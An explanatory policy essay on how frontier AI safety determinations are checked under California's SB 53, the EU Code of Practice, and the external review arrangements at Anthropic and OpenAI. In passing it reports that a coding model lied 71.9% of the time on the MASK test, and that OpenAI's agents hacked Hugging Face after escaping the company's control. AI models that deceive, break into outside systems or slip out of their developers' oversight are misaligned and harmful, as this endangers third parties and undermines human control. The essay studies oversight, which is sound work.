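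The Future of Life Institute has urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Numbers would leave less room for argument, but a developer could still dispute which models a threshold covers if it hadn't made that clear. According to Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

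Legal force may also make companies less willing to be precise. If Harrow commits to a threshold of a 15-point rise, the Attorney General can compare its trial result with that figure, but a commitment to "holistic judgement" leaves little to compare. SB 53 allows a company to adopt a weaker framework, though the company must justify it publicly.

The European Union asks for more than California. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the main risks, companies that sign the code's safety chapter must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must also leave a safety margin for problems such as poor elicitation.

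The Code also requires a company to give the EU's AI Office its reasons for considering the risk acceptable, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and random samples of inputs and outputs from its tests. The company must have qualified independent evaluators test the model as well, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for evaluators and found none.

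The Code does more to discourage vague wording than SB 53 does, because "significantly help" isn't measurable until a company attaches a test to it. But the company still chooses the test and the pass mark. Most of the detail goes to the AI Office and not to the public, so much depends on how closely officials there examine it.

### Who sees the evidence

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required outside auditors to check every year, starting in 2030, whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The delay was meant to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law has no such requirement, and a later Assembly analysis described the bill as a "very light-touch approach".

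*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The report recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of its thirteen writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI. A source grader would note those interests, though they wouldn't all bias the report in the same direction.

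So far, California has done more to investigate incidents than to verify determinations. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, cites a Politico report that the state's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Most of the incidents companies must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe. OpenAI, which once opposed the law, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation.

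California's Attorney General can use other laws and can demand documents. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), his office announced that it had served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September. It sued in November. The caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The suit alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and learned that it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face told it. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). No court has tested these claims yet, but they suggest that even an official with a subpoena may struggle to get a full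 record.

Other outsiders have access because a company agreed to it. Anthropic announced one of the two newest arrangements in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI announced the other in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Check | What outsiders see | What they may publish | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| External review under Anthropic's policy | The Risk Report with only legally necessary redactions, and probably answers to some questions | Any criticism, including of the redactions | Confidential information, such as a model's design, cost or size |
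| Six METR staff at Anthropic | Roughly what an employee sees | Their own reports, which Anthropic can't veto | Narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Whatever falls within each one's agreed scope | Their own findings | Confidential information; OpenAI can also request a delay |

Anthropic's policy requires it to commission an external review only if it concludes that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and significantly redacts its report. A determination that the model is below the threshold doesn't trigger a review, although commercial pressure favours that conclusion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can request a review at any time, but the result may be kept private. The policy also provides for a yearly outside check, but only of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures.

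Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, criticise the narrow trigger and conclude that the company will "effectively be grading its own homework". They still consider the Risk Reports valuable, partly because the reports cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic has also gone beyond its policy's minimum, which didn't require METR's reviews of the February and August reports.

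Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fits best on access, but a bank examiner works for the government and doesn't need the bank's invitation. Giving assessors access also doesn't make the evidence public, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed. At OpenAI, the value of each assessment will depend on its scope. An assessor who can study a model's behaviour but not the Safety Advisory Group's papers could find a dangerous ability without being able to explain how the company missed it.

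### The record an examiner would need

To redo a determination, an examiner needs access to the model. She must also be able to follow the company's reasoning, then give the same evidence to a second team that hasn't seen the conclusion. The table below applies the analytic standards to that task, and its last column covers only the arrangements' published terms.

| Item in the record | Why she needs it | Who gets it now |
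|---|---|---|
| The threshold's text on the day, with any written interpretation | To see whether the company changed its reading afterwards | The text is public; interpretations often aren't |
| Full test results, including the model version, prompts and abandoned runs | To find errors and weak elicitation | The public gets summaries, the EU's AI Office gets samples, and METR's staff at Anthropic may see more |
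| The baseline and the assumptions about untested steps | To separate measurement from judgement | Published unevenly |
| Each assessor's probability, written before discussion | To see how far they agreed | No arrangement requires it |
| The standard of proof, set before testing | To check the step from evidence to decision | No arrangement requires it |
| The decision paper, with rival explanations and dissents | To see what the company rejected and why | OpenAI promises to document its advisory group's reasoning internally and to publish its reasons for major releases |

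The missing items matter most when a case is close. An examiner with full test results could confirm that GPT-5.3-Codex passed three hacking tests, but she would need a note dated before the release to tell what OpenAI had meant by its framework. OpenAI's account would be much more convincing if the Safety Advisory Group had already written down that the safeguards depended on autonomy, but it would look like an excuse if nobody had raised the point until the safeguards turned out to be missing.

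SB 53 does little to preserve such notes. A company that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years, but that rule doesn't cover notes, transcripts or estimates that were never in the document. Employees who work on the most serious risks can partly make up for this by reporting suspected violations to the Attorney General, and the law protects them if they do. US intelligence analysts can similarly take complaints about ICD 203 to an ombuds.

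### Secrecy, cost and candour

Some of the record would be dangerous to publish, especially the biological tests. That justifies restricting who reads it, but not leaving it unwritten. Examiners with security clearance could read the whole record and publish a judgement on each step, with a description of what they left out. In its policy, Anthropic already asks external reviewers to say whether the redactions were justified and whether the hidden material bears on any disagreement, without revealing that material.

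Redoing every determination would be slow. Anthropic gives external reviewers 30 days to comment on a report, and a second team might need longer to work from raw evidence. An examiner could instead redo a random sample after the decisions are made. Suppose Harrow makes ten determinations a year, three of them badly reasoned, and the examiner redoes two. She has a 53% chance of picking at least one of the bad ones (1 − 7/10 × 6/9). Harrow wouldn't know in advance which two she would choose, so it would have to keep a proper record for all ten. A model near a threshold with severe consequences deserves a second opinion before release, so random checks wouldn't be enough for it.

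Candid records carry the same legal risk as published probabilities, and California's allegation that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous makes that risk more concrete. But a company relying on SB 53's good-faith exception must show that its statement was reasonable when made, and a dated file of evidence, estimates and dissents would be the best proof. Legislators could strengthen the incentive to keep such a file by giving companies some protection for estimates they record honestly and share with an examiner. They would have to word the protection so that a company couldn't escape liability by writing down a danger and then ignoring it.

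Form-filling is harder to prevent. Gallagher argues that an audit is of little use if the standards lack substance, and expects Anthropic would pass an audit of its California framework because the company designed it to be easy to satisfy. She points to financial accounting, where a specialist body under a federal regulator writes the rules, not the companies being audited. She also reports the opposing view of Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, that the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best standards.

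An examiner can avoid part of this disagreement by testing whether separate teams reach the same conclusion, instead of grading the company's documentation. A company can fill in every heading without learning whether its threshold is clear, but if three careful teams read the same file and reach different conclusions, it can't easily explain that away.
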